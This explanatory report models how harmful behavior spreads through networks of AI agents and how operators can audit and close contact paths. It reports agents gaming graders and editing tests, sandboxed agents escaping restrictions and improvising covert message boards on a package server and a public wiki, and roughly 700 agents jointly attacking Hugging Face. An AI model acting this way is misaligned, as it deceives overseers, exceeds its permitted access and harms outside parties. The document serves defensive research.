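# Slowing the spread of harmful behavior through networks of AI agents

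## How a behavior spreads from agent to agent, and where it can be interrupted

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and memory to carry out a task over many steps. Developers increasingly run agents in large groups and let them read one another's messages, files and finished work, so that each can build on what the others have done. Harmful behavior can spread through the same channels. Suppose thirty agents are fixing bugs in a large program and have been told not to change the automated tests. One agent, stuck on a hard bug, finds that it can edit a test so that its broken code passes. It submits the code and adds a line to the team's shared notes explaining how it passed the test. Four other agents read the notes. Two of them use the shortcut, and one of those two writes up a tidier version for later agents.

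These agents exchanged only text, and their weights, the numbers that training sets in a model, did not change. Techniques can spread this way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), coding agents adopted a forbidden way of passing a faulty test after seeing it in a record of their teammates' work. Goals can spread too. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), researchers planted a cause, such as whale conservation or the supremacy of AI over humans, in one agent of a coding team, and other agents dropped their work and recruited for it. The researchers also passed on bare instructions to create a file and tell the next agent to create it.

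A behavior persists through whatever text an agent carries forward. Within a single conversation, 70% of Vaid's agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a fresh problem, against 32% of agents that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Notes can transmit much more of a behavior, however, if they contain the material that prompts it. Papadopoulos and colleagues wiped their agents' conversations after every meeting, but the planted material survived in files, especially in the one file that the software loads into the agent's standing instructions at each start.

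### Contacts and states

The contact network consists of the agents and every path by which one agent's output can reach another. Two agents that never exchange a message are still in contact if one reads a file the other wrote. An agent's degree, k, is its number of contacts, and a hub is an agent or shared resource with far more contacts than most. The shared notes in the invented case are a hub, and so is a forum that every agent reads. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a security analysis of AI trading systems, points out that each post on such a forum reaches every agent except its author.

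Epidemiologists sort a population into states and track how people move between them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to agent sessions. A susceptible session has a clean context. An exposed session has received the harmful material but has not yet acted on it or passed it on. An affected session, called "infected" in epidemic models, acts on the material and can pass it on. A recovered session has stopped the behavior because the agent corrected itself or because someone reset it or cut it off. In disease models, an exposed person is already infected and incubating the disease, whereas an exposed agent may read the material, decline to act on it, and never become affected.

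Recovery gives no lasting protection. After a reset, the agent is susceptible again because its weights haven't changed, and if the note is still in the shared file, the agent may read it again within minutes. The closest textbook match is the SIRS model, in which immunity is temporary, as the physics review *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) describes.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that one affected agent converts. For each conversion the affected agent has to expose another agent, and that agent has to adopt the behavior. Write c for the average number of agents it exposes while affected, and q for the chance that an agent exposed once adopts. Then

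R = c × q.

The first factor, c, depends on how fast an affected agent makes contacts and for how long. If the agent exposes λ others an hour, and recovers, shuts down or loses its links at a rate of γ per hour, it keeps exposing others for 1/γ hours on average, so c = λ/γ. Suppose each affected agent in the invented case exposes three others an hour for five hours, and one exposed agent in ten adopts the behavior. Then c is 15 and R is 1.5.

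At R = 1.5, one affected agent leads to 1.5 others on average, those lead to 2.25, and the tenth generation alone has nearly 58. Below the epidemic threshold of R = 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the chain dies out. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same condition in terms of contacts, writing that material with an infection probability p tends to spread exponentially if agents meet more than 1/p others. For p = 0.2, that is more than five others.

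Below the threshold the average size of an outbreak follows from adding up the generations. The first agent counts as 1, it converts R others, each of those converts R more, and so on:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

With R = 0.5, the average outbreak reaches 2 agents, counting the first. With R = 0.8 it reaches 5, and with R = 0.95 it reaches 20. So a small reduction in R helps an operator most when R is just below the threshold of 1. Reducing R from 0.95 to 0.8 spares an average of 15 agents per outbreak, while the same reduction from 0.5 to 0.35 spares about half an agent.

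The formula gives the size of one outbreak, and a large network may have many. *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface*, a study of infections that people catch from animals, multiplies the outbreak size by the number of separate introductions. If twenty agents discover the shortcut independently and R is 0.8, about a hundred agents will end up using it. Wu and colleagues conclude that training agents to deviate less often on their own reduces the number of outbreaks but does not by itself change R.

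Above the threshold, a large outbreak is possible but not certain, because the first few affected agents may happen to convert nobody. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the chance that an outbreak dies out this way as 1/Rⁿ, where n is the number of initial cases. At R = 1.5, an outbreak with one initial case dies out two times in three, and one with five initial cases dies out only about 13% of the time. A few incidents that died out are therefore weak evidence that a network is below its threshold. When an outbreak does take hold in a closed group, it slows down as affected agents increasingly reach others that are already affected.

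R depends on the group a technique spreads through as well as on the technique itself. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* explains that a disease's R varies with the contact rate even when infectiousness and duration are fixed, and that a value from one place may not hold in another. Similarly, a shortcut that dies out in a team of six agents with private workspaces may spread through sixty agents that share a notebook. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that minor changes in how agents connect can produce dramatic changes in the whole group. This can happen when a minor change moves R across 1.

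A single average can also hide the route that sustains an outbreak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with two classes of agent. Networked agents write messages and shared files, and more isolated tool agents use some of that output. Each affected networked agent converts 0.75 others of its own class and 0.40 tool agents. Each affected tool agent converts 0.45 others of its own class and 0.55 networked agents. Neither class could sustain the spread alone, because 0.75 and 0.45 are below 1, but conversion back and forth between the classes is enough to sustain it. The matrix of all four numbers has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.09, which means that the affected population grows by about 9% per generation once the mix of the two classes has settled.

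### Which measure lowers which quantity

Every measure an operator can take against the spread acts on one of these factors. The table applies each measure separately to the invented case, where R starts at 1.5. The effect sizes are also invented, to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Measure | What it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hub protection | Lowers c: the agents or resources with the most contacts stop passing the behavior on | Average exposures fall from 15 to 10; R = 1.0 |
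| Exposure throttling | Lowers c through the contact rate λ | Contacts fall from 3 to 2 an hour; R = 1.0 |
| Content quarantine | Removes exposures: the harmful text never reaches some of its readers | A third of exposures disappear; R = 1.0 |
| Isolation | Lowers c by shortening the affected period 1/γ | Period falls from 5 hours to 3; R = 0.9 |
| Agent-level filtering | Lowers q: the agent reads the text and does not adopt it | q falls from 0.10 to 0.06; R = 0.9 |

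Because the factors multiply, measures that are weak alone can be effective together. Throttling and isolation combined leave 2 contacts an hour for 3 hours, so c is 6, R is 0.6, and outbreaks average 2.5 agents. In the two-class illustration, message isolation, quarantined imports, state that agents cannot alter, and faster removal together lower the growth factor from 1.09 to 0.38, even though they close none of the four routes completely.

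*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* notes that a tenfold increase in each agent's reach cancels out a tenfold drop in the chance of adoption, and that reach grows by roughly this much when a team of ten moves from private messages between pairs to a forum shared by a hundred.

Isolating the agent that discovered the shortcut doesn't remove the line it left in the notes, which continues to expose readers long after that agent has ended. A shared file is better thought of as a member of the network, with its own contacts and a very long affected period. Content quarantine ends that period.

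### One source or several

R = c × q assumes that a single contact can be enough to spread a behavior. Sociologists call this simple contagion. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) contrasts it with complex contagion, in which a person adopts a behavior only after contact with two or more sources. Complex contagion depends on the number of sources, which is easy to confuse with the number of exposures. In a simple contagion with probability P per exposure, the chance of adoption after E exposures is 1 − (1 − P)^E. Ten notes from one colleague, each with a 10% chance of persuading, therefore give a 65% chance of adoption. An agent that needs to see two colleagues use a shortcut before trying it won't adopt it after those ten notes, but will after one note from a second colleague.

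Centola and Macy give several reasons why people wait for a second source. An act may be worthwhile only if others join in, a claim may not be credible until someone else confirms it, or a practice may seem illegitimate until they see others doing it. They also include emotions spreading through crowds, which is harder to imagine among coding agents.

Whether a contagion is simple or complex changes which links matter. If a single link joins two teams of agents, a simple contagion can cross it, but a complex one stalls because no agent in the second team has more than one affected contact. A complex contagion needs several links between the teams, which Centola and Macy call a wide bridge. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) gives operators a reason not to rely on this barrier. In its model, random long-distance links speed up even a complex contagion once a few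 individuals adopt below their threshold, at rates as low as one over the square root of the population, or about 1% for 10,000 agents.

Experiments on AI agents have found evidence of both simple and complex contagion. In Vaid's, seeing one accepted cheat was usually enough to make an agent cheat, and seeing more raised the rate, which is close to simple contagion. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) found the S-shaped response of complex contagion. In its simulated networks of 30 agents, a belief spread to 67% of agents on average when neighbors shared neighbors, against 43% in more random networks. Even there, agents with a credulous persona adopted the belief from one peer, and skeptical ones never did. These were small models giving one-word answers about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, which they couldn't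 check. An agent can check working code by running it and seeing the test pass, so for techniques Vaid's result is probably the better guide, and R = c × q the safer assumption. Beliefs and goals may well need more endorsement to spread.

### Where the comparison with disease is weak

An agent stuck on a task looks for a way through, whereas people don't go looking for influenza. A place that holds working answers therefore attracts readers, as when OpenAI's agents exchanged answers and workarounds on a public wiki. The number of contacts rises when the technique is more useful or the work is harder. The agents that seek out a shortcut are also likely to be the ones most willing to use it, so multiplying an average c by an average q will understate R. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), honest solutions diluted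 the cheats across the full set of problems as code passed from agent to agent. But on hard problems, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating persisted in several chains after the agent that began it had left.

Agents also rewrite what they pass on. In one of Hu and colleagues' chains, the justifications attached to a cheat became more frequent and more persuasive from hop to hop, and cheating increased with them. The agents that cheated in Vaid's work wrote their own code. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that some planted ideologies were lost as agents retold them, but the agents' habit of passing something on did not weaken. An agent can improve a technique in one step because it understands what the technique is for, whereas a biological virus changes through copying errors and improves only through selection. A value of q measured on the first version may therefore be out of date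 three hops later, and a filter that looks for the original wording will miss reworded versions.

Spread also depends on whether an agent shares what it has taken in. In the same experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some agents that had taken in the material got absorbed in a leftover coding task and never mentioned it to the next agent. Others refused it outright. Agents with a short warning about self-spreading ideas in their instructions often went further and persuaded the affected agent to rewrite its own files, so contact that could have spread the behavior helped the affected agent recover instead. The simple formula doesn't account for this because it treats the recovery rate γ as fixed, while in a network of agents γ can depend on who else is in the conversation.

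## Finding every path by which agents can reach one another

To limit how many others an affected agent exposes, an operator has to know which agents it can reach. Developers create some paths on purpose by letting agents message each other, delegate work to subagents, post on boards, and read from libraries of finished work. Other paths exist because separate sessions happen to share a network, a cache of downloaded software, an account on a test website, or the public internet. A map based only on design documents will miss these unplanned paths.

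A safer rule is that agent A can reach agent B if A can change anything that B may later read. To apply it, the operator lists what each session can read and write to, and treats anything that one session can write to and another can read as a possible contact, even if the two run at different times. When A and B share nothing directly, A may still be able to reach B through intermediate steps, for example by making a server post to a website that B reads.

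A single shared resource can connect every agent to every other. If n agents can all read and write the same file, there are n(n − 1) one-way paths between them. The thirty bug-fixing agents have 870 such paths through their shared notes. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that found an unplanned message board in July 2026 had about 1.4 million.

Listing everything a session can write to is harder than listing everything it can read. In both OpenAI incidents below, agents had access to a service for reading or downloading, but they found a way to leave text there.

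### Google DeepMind's shared library

Google DeepMind asked 100 agents, all running its Gemini 3.1 Pro model, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. The researchers provided three channels: a public bulletin board, private messages, and a knowledge library to which the system added every proof that passed the automatic grader (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*).

The run began at 11:18. At 12:15, when the agents had solved 37 problems, one of them discovered how to get false proofs past the grader. Over the next 27 minutes the agents "solved" the remaining 34. The average time per problem fell from about 92 seconds to about 48, although the remaining problems were presumably harder.

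The method spread mainly through the library. Agents that browsed it for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out how they had passed, and wrote the method into their own reference files, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Later, agents also shared the method in private messages. By then, deleting the false proofs from the library would have left the method in those files and messages.

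The researchers sorted the 100 agents by what they did. Nine exploiters ignored the rule against cheating. Five converts held back at first but joined in after seeing others go unpunished and the supply of problems shrink. Twenty-four whistleblowers refused to cheat and tried to raise the alarm, but failed to stop it. The other 62 never noticed the cheating.

Each problem closed permanently once any agent had submitted an accepted proof, so fourteen agents were enough to exhaust the problem set. Where agents draw on a common pool like this, a few affected agents can use up all of it, so the number affected is a poor guide to the damage.

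Excluding the agent that discovered the cheat, 37 agents noticed it and 13 of them (35%) used it. That rate covers the whole episode, during which an agent may have seen many false proofs, so q, the chance of adoption after one exposure, was probably lower. The spread stopped because the problems ran out while most agents were still unaware of the cheat, so a longer list of problems would probably have led to more cheating.

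The Next Web draws on the researchers' paper to argue that closing such channels would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit, since the whistleblowers found the false proofs in the same library. The claim about prevention is right for the first agent that cheated but doubtful for the rest. A hundred agents had worked for 57 minutes before one of them found the flaw. At that rate, a rough estimate from a single event, we would expect only about half a discovery in another 27 minutes, so most of the 13 agents that cheated must have learned the method from others. The discoverer alone might still have used it on many of the remaining problems, so separating the agents would have reduced the number that cheated more reliably than it reduced the damage.

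### OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation

OpenAI meant its agents to work alone in ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Roughly 1,200 of them met on a message board they had made inside Artifactory, the server from which the sandboxes downloaded software packages. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI let on site, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by July 13 and about 700 agents that took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

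The July board was not the first. The timeline below combines METR's findings with those in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking others for a missing file |
| May 13 | Other agents discover such notes and begin adding their own |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team observes an agent using the board |
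| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Agent activity overloads the server; OpenAI rebuilds it, which also clears the board |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | An agent starts a new board, and more than 50 agents join within a few hours |
| July 10–11 | OpenAI launches further batches of agents, and many of them join |
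| July 11 | Message traffic peaks; most agents then using the board join the attack |
| July 12 | A large share of the runs end at the same moment |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts the agents' access |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |

The rebuild in early July was an unplanned test of closing a path. OpenAI removed the shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. These changes fixed the flaws OpenAI knew of, but every sandbox could still reach the same server. The agents found another way to leave text there and had a new board about a day after the tests resumed.

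OpenAI also notes that the research model behind most of the July activity had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed. A model's weights stay fixed during a single outbreak, but training a model on sessions in which agents gained from an unofficial board may reward looking for one. In a training run that contributed to this model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, while more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Training is therefore a path from earlier sessions to later ones that stays open even when a server is rebuilt.

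Agents were far more likely to end up on the board when no OpenAI model had ever solved their task. Such tasks made up 198 of the 898 in the test (22%) but 93% of those that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to participate when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. An operator can use both facts by checking before a run that the tasks have solutions and by watching the longest-running sessions most closely.

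The board's growth can't give us a reproduction number, because OpenAI kept adding agents and many of them came to the board on their own when they were stuck. The attack better shows adoption among agents already in contact. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. Among all agents that used the board at any time in the period, about 58% joined. A few agents coordinated much of the work, so the 533 agents' decisions were not independent.

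The fall in activity after July 11 is weak evidence of recovery, because it could have happened without any agent reconsidering what it was doing. Many runs ended together on July 12, including those of all the central coordinators of the attack that METR had identified, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face then shut the agents out.

METR's totals are more reliable than its details. It estimates that its data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized messages that passed through the package server. But METR had only six days on site to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it used AI agents for much of the reading, and they made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. METR also had to reconstruct when individual actions happened.

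The remaining few percent matter when drawing a contact map. The agents used at least one other board on the same server, which had been active about five hours before the main one. They also exchanged files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. Anyone who stopped searching after finding the main board would have left these paths open.

### DSEWiki, May to July 2026

The July agents met on a server inside OpenAI. In an earlier incident, agents met on the public internet, on a German-language programming wiki called DSEWiki that people had edited about 20 times in the past decade. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues recovered about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's (*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, 2026). The agents appear to have been working on timed web searches, with only about a minute to answer some questions. They could read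 the web but were not supposed to be able to write to it. They used the wiki to request and pool answers and to share ways around their restrictions.

Agents made their first recorded attempt to edit a public wiki on May 11. On May 24 they made their first successful post on DSEWiki, and for the next three weeks they mostly left lists of useful links. Activity jumped on June 16. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents made about 13,000 edits in the following week, more than two-thirds of all the edits Von Arx and colleagues found. The agents also began to address one another directly during this period, and they kept posting while a moderator deleted their pages.

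On June 20 an agent posted a technique for getting around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked. This is similar to the speed in the DeepMind case, where the whole spread took 27 minutes. People who check a shared resource once a day, or even once an hour, will usually see a technique only after it has spread to other agents.

Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on June 21. The agents, which had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst on July 1 and 2. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI found the board and intervened. The timing supports this inference, but OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company confirmed the incident, which it described as a case of misalignment,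 only after Reuters had reported it.

The number of agents involved is uncertain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 distinct names, but the agents chose their own names, so one agent could have used several names or shared one with others. The public record also omits agents that read the wiki without posting, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out what share of the agents that saw a technique adopted it.

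Von Arx and colleagues believe that these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, agents on two unrelated kinds of task independently turned services meant for reading into message boards within the same few weeks. Volunteers looking for more examples found new sites within days of the first report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

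### Auditing a deployment before it runs

All three records were made after the fact, but Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab looked for such paths in advance. They examined 14 deployment cases from 15 public code repositories, covering agents that write code, use browsers and phones, or operate business software. They read the default settings and published launch instructions, and ran five tests on selected setups.

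The researchers' clearest test involved mini-SWE-agent, a program that runs coding agents in Docker containers, which are partly isolated environments on one machine. They started two containers as the program normally would, put a small service in container A, and tried to read it from container B. The read failed before A had published anything. After A published three freshly generated markers, B received them exactly, although the containers shared no folder. Docker had placed both on its default network. When the researchers switched off networking for B, the read failed again, but B could still run its own code.

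These are the cases most relevant to contact between runs.

| Setup | What separate runs share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent with Docker | Docker's default network | Data crossed; turning off the receiver's network blocked it |
| Harbor with Docker | No common network: each project gets its own | A direct read from the other container timed out |
| Inspect's generated Docker templates | No network: the template turns it off | Source code only; no transfer test |
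| WebArena through BrowserGym and AgentLab | Web applications and user accounts | A possible path, according to the source code; scheduling rules limit overlap |
| SWE-bench Pro scoring | A workspace, for attempts at the same task with the same output folder | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
| τ-bench retail | No common data: each trial loads a fresh copy | Two loads produced independent copies |

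Mini-SWE-agent and Harbor both use containers, and the difference in outcome came from how their networks were arranged. An operator also has to look for paths above the network level, such as shared web applications. Two agents with separate browsers may still log in to the same shop or forum, where one can leave text that the other reads.

Wu and colleagues found that different groups launch coding and terminal tests through different sandbox services, with different boundaries. An operator therefore cannot tell from a test's name which paths agents can use to reach one another. The operator has to audit the software it runs and repeat the audit when that software changes.

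An operator can easily repeat the marker test by writing a random string from one session and trying to read it from another, through every service that both can use. Two checks make the result trustworthy. The operator first tries to read the string before writing it, and a failure rules out a leftover copy. After writing it, the operator reads it back from the sending session. If that works, a later failure in the other session comes from the boundary and not from a broken test. Wu and colleagues made the second check in the Harbor test.

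The audit covers less than the incidents do. It gave container B the address of container A and involved no language model, so it tested whether data could cross, not whether an agent would discover the path. A possible path becomes a contact only when one session takes in what another has left. The incidents make it unwise to assume that agents will leave a possible path unused. In July, an agent found an unused path on a server that OpenAI's security staff had just repaired. The agent was stuck, which gave it a reason to keep looking.

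### Closing the paths that agents do not need

The setups that passed the audit suggest ways to close a path without stopping the work. An operator can turn off networking when a task doesn't need it, give each session its own network, or load a fresh copy of the data for every run. Similarly, if each sandbox starts with the software packages it needs, or with a private copy of the server, agents have no shared place to leave notes.

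OpenAI went further after July. It moved the sessions in the affected research environment into sandboxes built on small virtual machines, which separate an agent's code more strictly from the host computer, and at first denied them all outbound network access. It blocked the package server and later removed it from that environment entirely. For the longer term, OpenAI describes these changes:

- Research sessions may reach only a controlled list of outside destinations.
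- High-risk sessions get no internet access, whether directly or through another system, except for a cached service that some tasks need.
- The sandbox and the wider computing cluster enforce separate network limits, so that a failure in one leaves the other standing.
- Sessions and compromised services cannot alter their own network boundaries.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any supporting service that the sessions can still reach.

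The last of these addresses the mistake of early July most directly, because it treats a shared service as part of the boundary. When OpenAI described the changes in August 2026, several were still in progress, and it reported their intended effects but no measured ones. The exception for a cached service also needs testing, because OpenAI's logs recorded agents writing to an outside site on May 26 through an earlier web cache, which was meant to provide controlled access to web pages.

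Closing a path helps less if agents replace it. In the hypothetical case from the previous section, an affected agent exposes 15 others and converts one in ten, so R is 1.5. Suppose two-thirds of those exposures pass through the shared notes. Closing the notes leaves 5 exposures, and R falls to 0.5. But if the agents move half of the lost contacts to another shared service, 10 exposures remain and R is 1.0, which is the threshold. In the July incident, agents replaced nearly all the contacts they lost. An operator therefore gains most by closing all the known paths at once, and should repeat the marker test afterward in case a new one has appeared.

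Splitting a large network into separate groups limits the size of an outbreak even where R stays above 1. If sixty agents share a notebook, they can all pick up a shortcut from a single discovery. If they work in ten teams of six with no path between teams, one discovery can reach at most six agents, and three independent discoveries can reach at most eighteen. Operators can calculate this limit without knowing c or q, which they can rarely measure in advance. But the limit holds only if the separation is complete, since one forgotten shared cache would reconnect the ten teams.

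Some researchers would rather give agents a channel than take channels away. Clark suggests that agents denied a way to communicate tend to improvise one, and quotes the DeepMind researchers' call for "explicit, transparent, and auditable communication primitives", meaning official channels that people and other agents can inspect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lends this some support. It traces the improvised boards to models that had learned to work together in training, where OpenAI gave them a collaboration tool. When they later had no such tool, they looked for partners anyway. Typically, one agent left a note for its own later use, and another found it and realized that other agents were present.

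An official channel has the advantage of leaving a record. DeepMind's researchers could reconstruct their case in detail because the agents used channels that the researchers had built. But the cheat spread through those channels within half an hour, while no one was watching. There is also no evidence that agents with an official board stop looking for other paths. A board is most useful for agents that have a reason to cooperate. Agents taking separate tests have no such reason, and a board would give them the contact that the test is meant to exclude.

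### How agents converged on the same site

Closing a path permanently requires knowing how agents find it, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how they found DSEWiki. Their use of the package server is easier to explain. Every sandbox had access to that server and to little else, so agents that got stuck and looked around would all have come across it. Agents on the open web could have gone to any of a vast number of sites, yet thousands of their posts ended up on DSEWiki, which had been almost inactive for ten years.

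Wu and colleagues list several possible explanations. The sessions may have passed on the site's location through another path that no one has found yet. A common input in their tasks may have led them there. They may have found the site independently, or picked up its location from something already on the public web. Willison adds that the model may have learned the address in training, so that new agents had it from the start. He called the question open in September 2026 and asked OpenAI to confirm or deny his guess.

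Agents may have found the wiki independently, because agents running the same model tend to reason alike. Willison writes that the investigators found it by asking Kimi K3, a model from a different company, for the general kind of sites that agents might use. Among wikis, Kimi K3 listed DSEWiki's type of software second. If another company's model lists that software so high, many copies of one model could choose it without communicating. This explains the choice of software better than the choice of one particular site, although the first agents to arrive left pages that later ones could find.

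OpenAI could distinguish these explanations using its records of the agents' reasoning and actions. An agent that discovered the wiki independently would have searched for it first. One that learned of it from another session would have read the address somewhere, and one that learned of it in training would have gone straight there. If agents discovered the wiki independently, an operator would have to block a whole class of sites. Blocking DSEWiki alone would do little, because the next agents could settle on another old wiki that runs the same software. If agents learned of it from another session, the operator would have to find and close the hidden path, and if they learned of it in training, the operator would have to retrain the model.

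## Estimating whether a behavior will spread

A contact map shows where a behavior could spread. To judge whether it will, an operator needs to know how often agents start the behavior with no example to copy, how many others each affected agent exposes, and how many of those adopt the behavior and pass it on. These need separate measurements, because a network can do well on one and badly on another. Wu and colleagues propose counting starts in long runs of ordinary tasks, measuring adoption by deliberately giving agents harmful material, and tracing onward spread in groups of agents whose every read and write is logged.

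### How often a behavior starts

Let p be the probability that an agent doing ordinary work starts the behavior at any one decision, and let M be the number of decisions that all the agents make. If the decisions are independent, the chance that nobody starts is (1 − p)^M, so the chance of at least one start is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

If p is 1 in 100,000 and M is 100,000, the chance is about 63%. A thousand agents, each making a hundred decisions a day, reach 100,000 decisions in one day, and after a week the chance is above 99.9%. A tester who ran 10,000 trials of the same agent would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the behavior even once.

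In practice, agents' decisions are not fully independent. Wu and colleagues note that shared prompts, similar workloads and a common model version can make failures cluster. If the average rate stays the same, clustering makes the quiet periods longer, but several agents then start at once. This is worse for the operator because an outbreak that starts with several agents is less likely to die out by chance.

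Testers can learn little about p from small tests. If 20 ordinary tasks produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 13.9% at the 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 decisions in which no agent starts the harmful behavior on its own. Only a live deployment is likely to supply that many decisions, and its operator has to check what each agent had read beforehand to avoid counting copied behavior as a new start.

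### How many agents are exposed

The contact map overstates exposures because agents do not read everything they can reach. In Google DeepMind's shared library, most agents never noticed the cheating. To measure c, the operator logs which session read which text and counts the distinct agents that each affected agent exposed for as long as it was affected.

R is easy to underestimate by counting conversions over too short a period. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks on agents, projects new infections per cycle by multiplying the number of peers an agent contacts in a cycle by the attack's success rate. It then assumes that 5% of affected agents recover in each cycle, or 50% where operators respond quickly. Suppose an agent contacts two new peers per cycle and converts 30% of them. It makes 0.6 conversions per cycle, which looks safely below the threshold of 1. But at 5%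 recovery, the agent stays affected for 20 cycles on average, so R is 12. At 50% recovery, it stays affected for two cycles on average, and R is 1.2.

Repeated contacts cause the opposite error. If the agent meets the same two peers in every cycle, it can pass the behavior to at most those two, however long it stays affected.

### How often an exposed agent adopts

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called RogueHandoff-20 to measure how agents respond to harmful work that is already under way. It has 20 scenarios, including a customer refund, a software release and the handling of a patient's data. In each, the agent has two tools for inspecting the case, one that commits a violation and one that resolves the case safely. The researchers ran every scenario under three conditions:

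- Normal task: the agent receives a legitimate assignment.
- Direct request: the agent is asked outright to do the harmful thing.
- Inherited trajectory: the agent takes over a session in which another model has accepted the same harmful request, inspected the case and issued the harmful command, which has not yet run. The only new instruction is "Continue".

A version of Qwen3.8-27B with weakened refusals wrote the inherited trajectories. The researchers counted harm only when the new agent itself carried out the violation, according to a log it could not alter.

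| Model, as named by its provider | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-flash-ioa (command shown as text) | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, through a third party (command shown as text) | 0% | 21% | 53% |

The last two services would not accept an unfinished command, so the researchers wrote it out as text and kept those results separate. Across the other four models, the rate of harm was 0–5% on normal tasks and 40–95% after an inherited trajectory, so an agent may continue a harmful act even if it almost never starts one.

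A model's record of refusing harmful requests will tend to understate how often it adopts harmful work from other agents. With deepseek-v4-flash, nine scenarios led to harm under an inherited trajectory but not under a direct request, and none showed the reverse. With glm-5.3-ioa, there were seven such scenarios and again none showed the reverse. The Qwen result adds little evidence, because the model tested was the same weakened one that wrote the trajectories, and it complied with 90% of direct requests.

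The researchers also cut trajectories short to see which part had the effect. In 60 such runs with glm-5.3-flash-ioa, the agent did harm in 6 of the 22 where the cut left a complete command, and in none of the 38 where the cut fell during reasoning or ordinary text. A complete command seems to have more influence than a long argument for it. In the same test, deepseek-v4-flash did no harm, but it never resolved a case safely either. It timed out in 22 runs and ended 38 with nothing settled, so an evaluator who counted only harm would have wrongly concluded that it resisted the behavior.

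These rates are rough. Each model had one run per scenario and condition, and glm-5.3-ioa's 11 harmful outcomes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 77%. The exposure was also artificial. An inherited trajectory sits in the agent's own history, where it probably has more influence than a line in a teammate's notes, so these rates are likely higher than q for shared notes. However, they leave out agents that took up the plan but failed to complete the harmful act. The test also ended after one hop, so no agent could pass anything on.

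### What happens after the first hop

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured onward spread. In their coding-team experiment, six agents worked on a shared project for 30 turns each. One of them began with instructions to promote a cause and could only send direct messages. A language model had revised those instructions over several generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. Because the instructions were selected this way, an ordinary bad idea would probably spread less.

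To score adoption, the researchers warned each agent at the end that its conversation was about to be erased and let it write to its memory file once more. Another model rated the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. For whale conservation, an agent that retold the story it had heard and asked others to pass it on scored 1. To score 3, an agent had to advocate in its own way, such as by planning a conservation tool. This strict standard avoids counting agents that were only being polite, but it also leaves out agents that relay a message without embracing it. An estimate of R would have to include those agents, since they expose others to the message.

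Adoption depended on both the model and the cause. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign causes spread more widely, and agents running Haiku adopted whale conservation although they rejected AI supremacy. The selection process may explain part of the difference, because the researchers refined the harmful instructions only on Gemini 3 Flash, after attempts on Haiku had failed.

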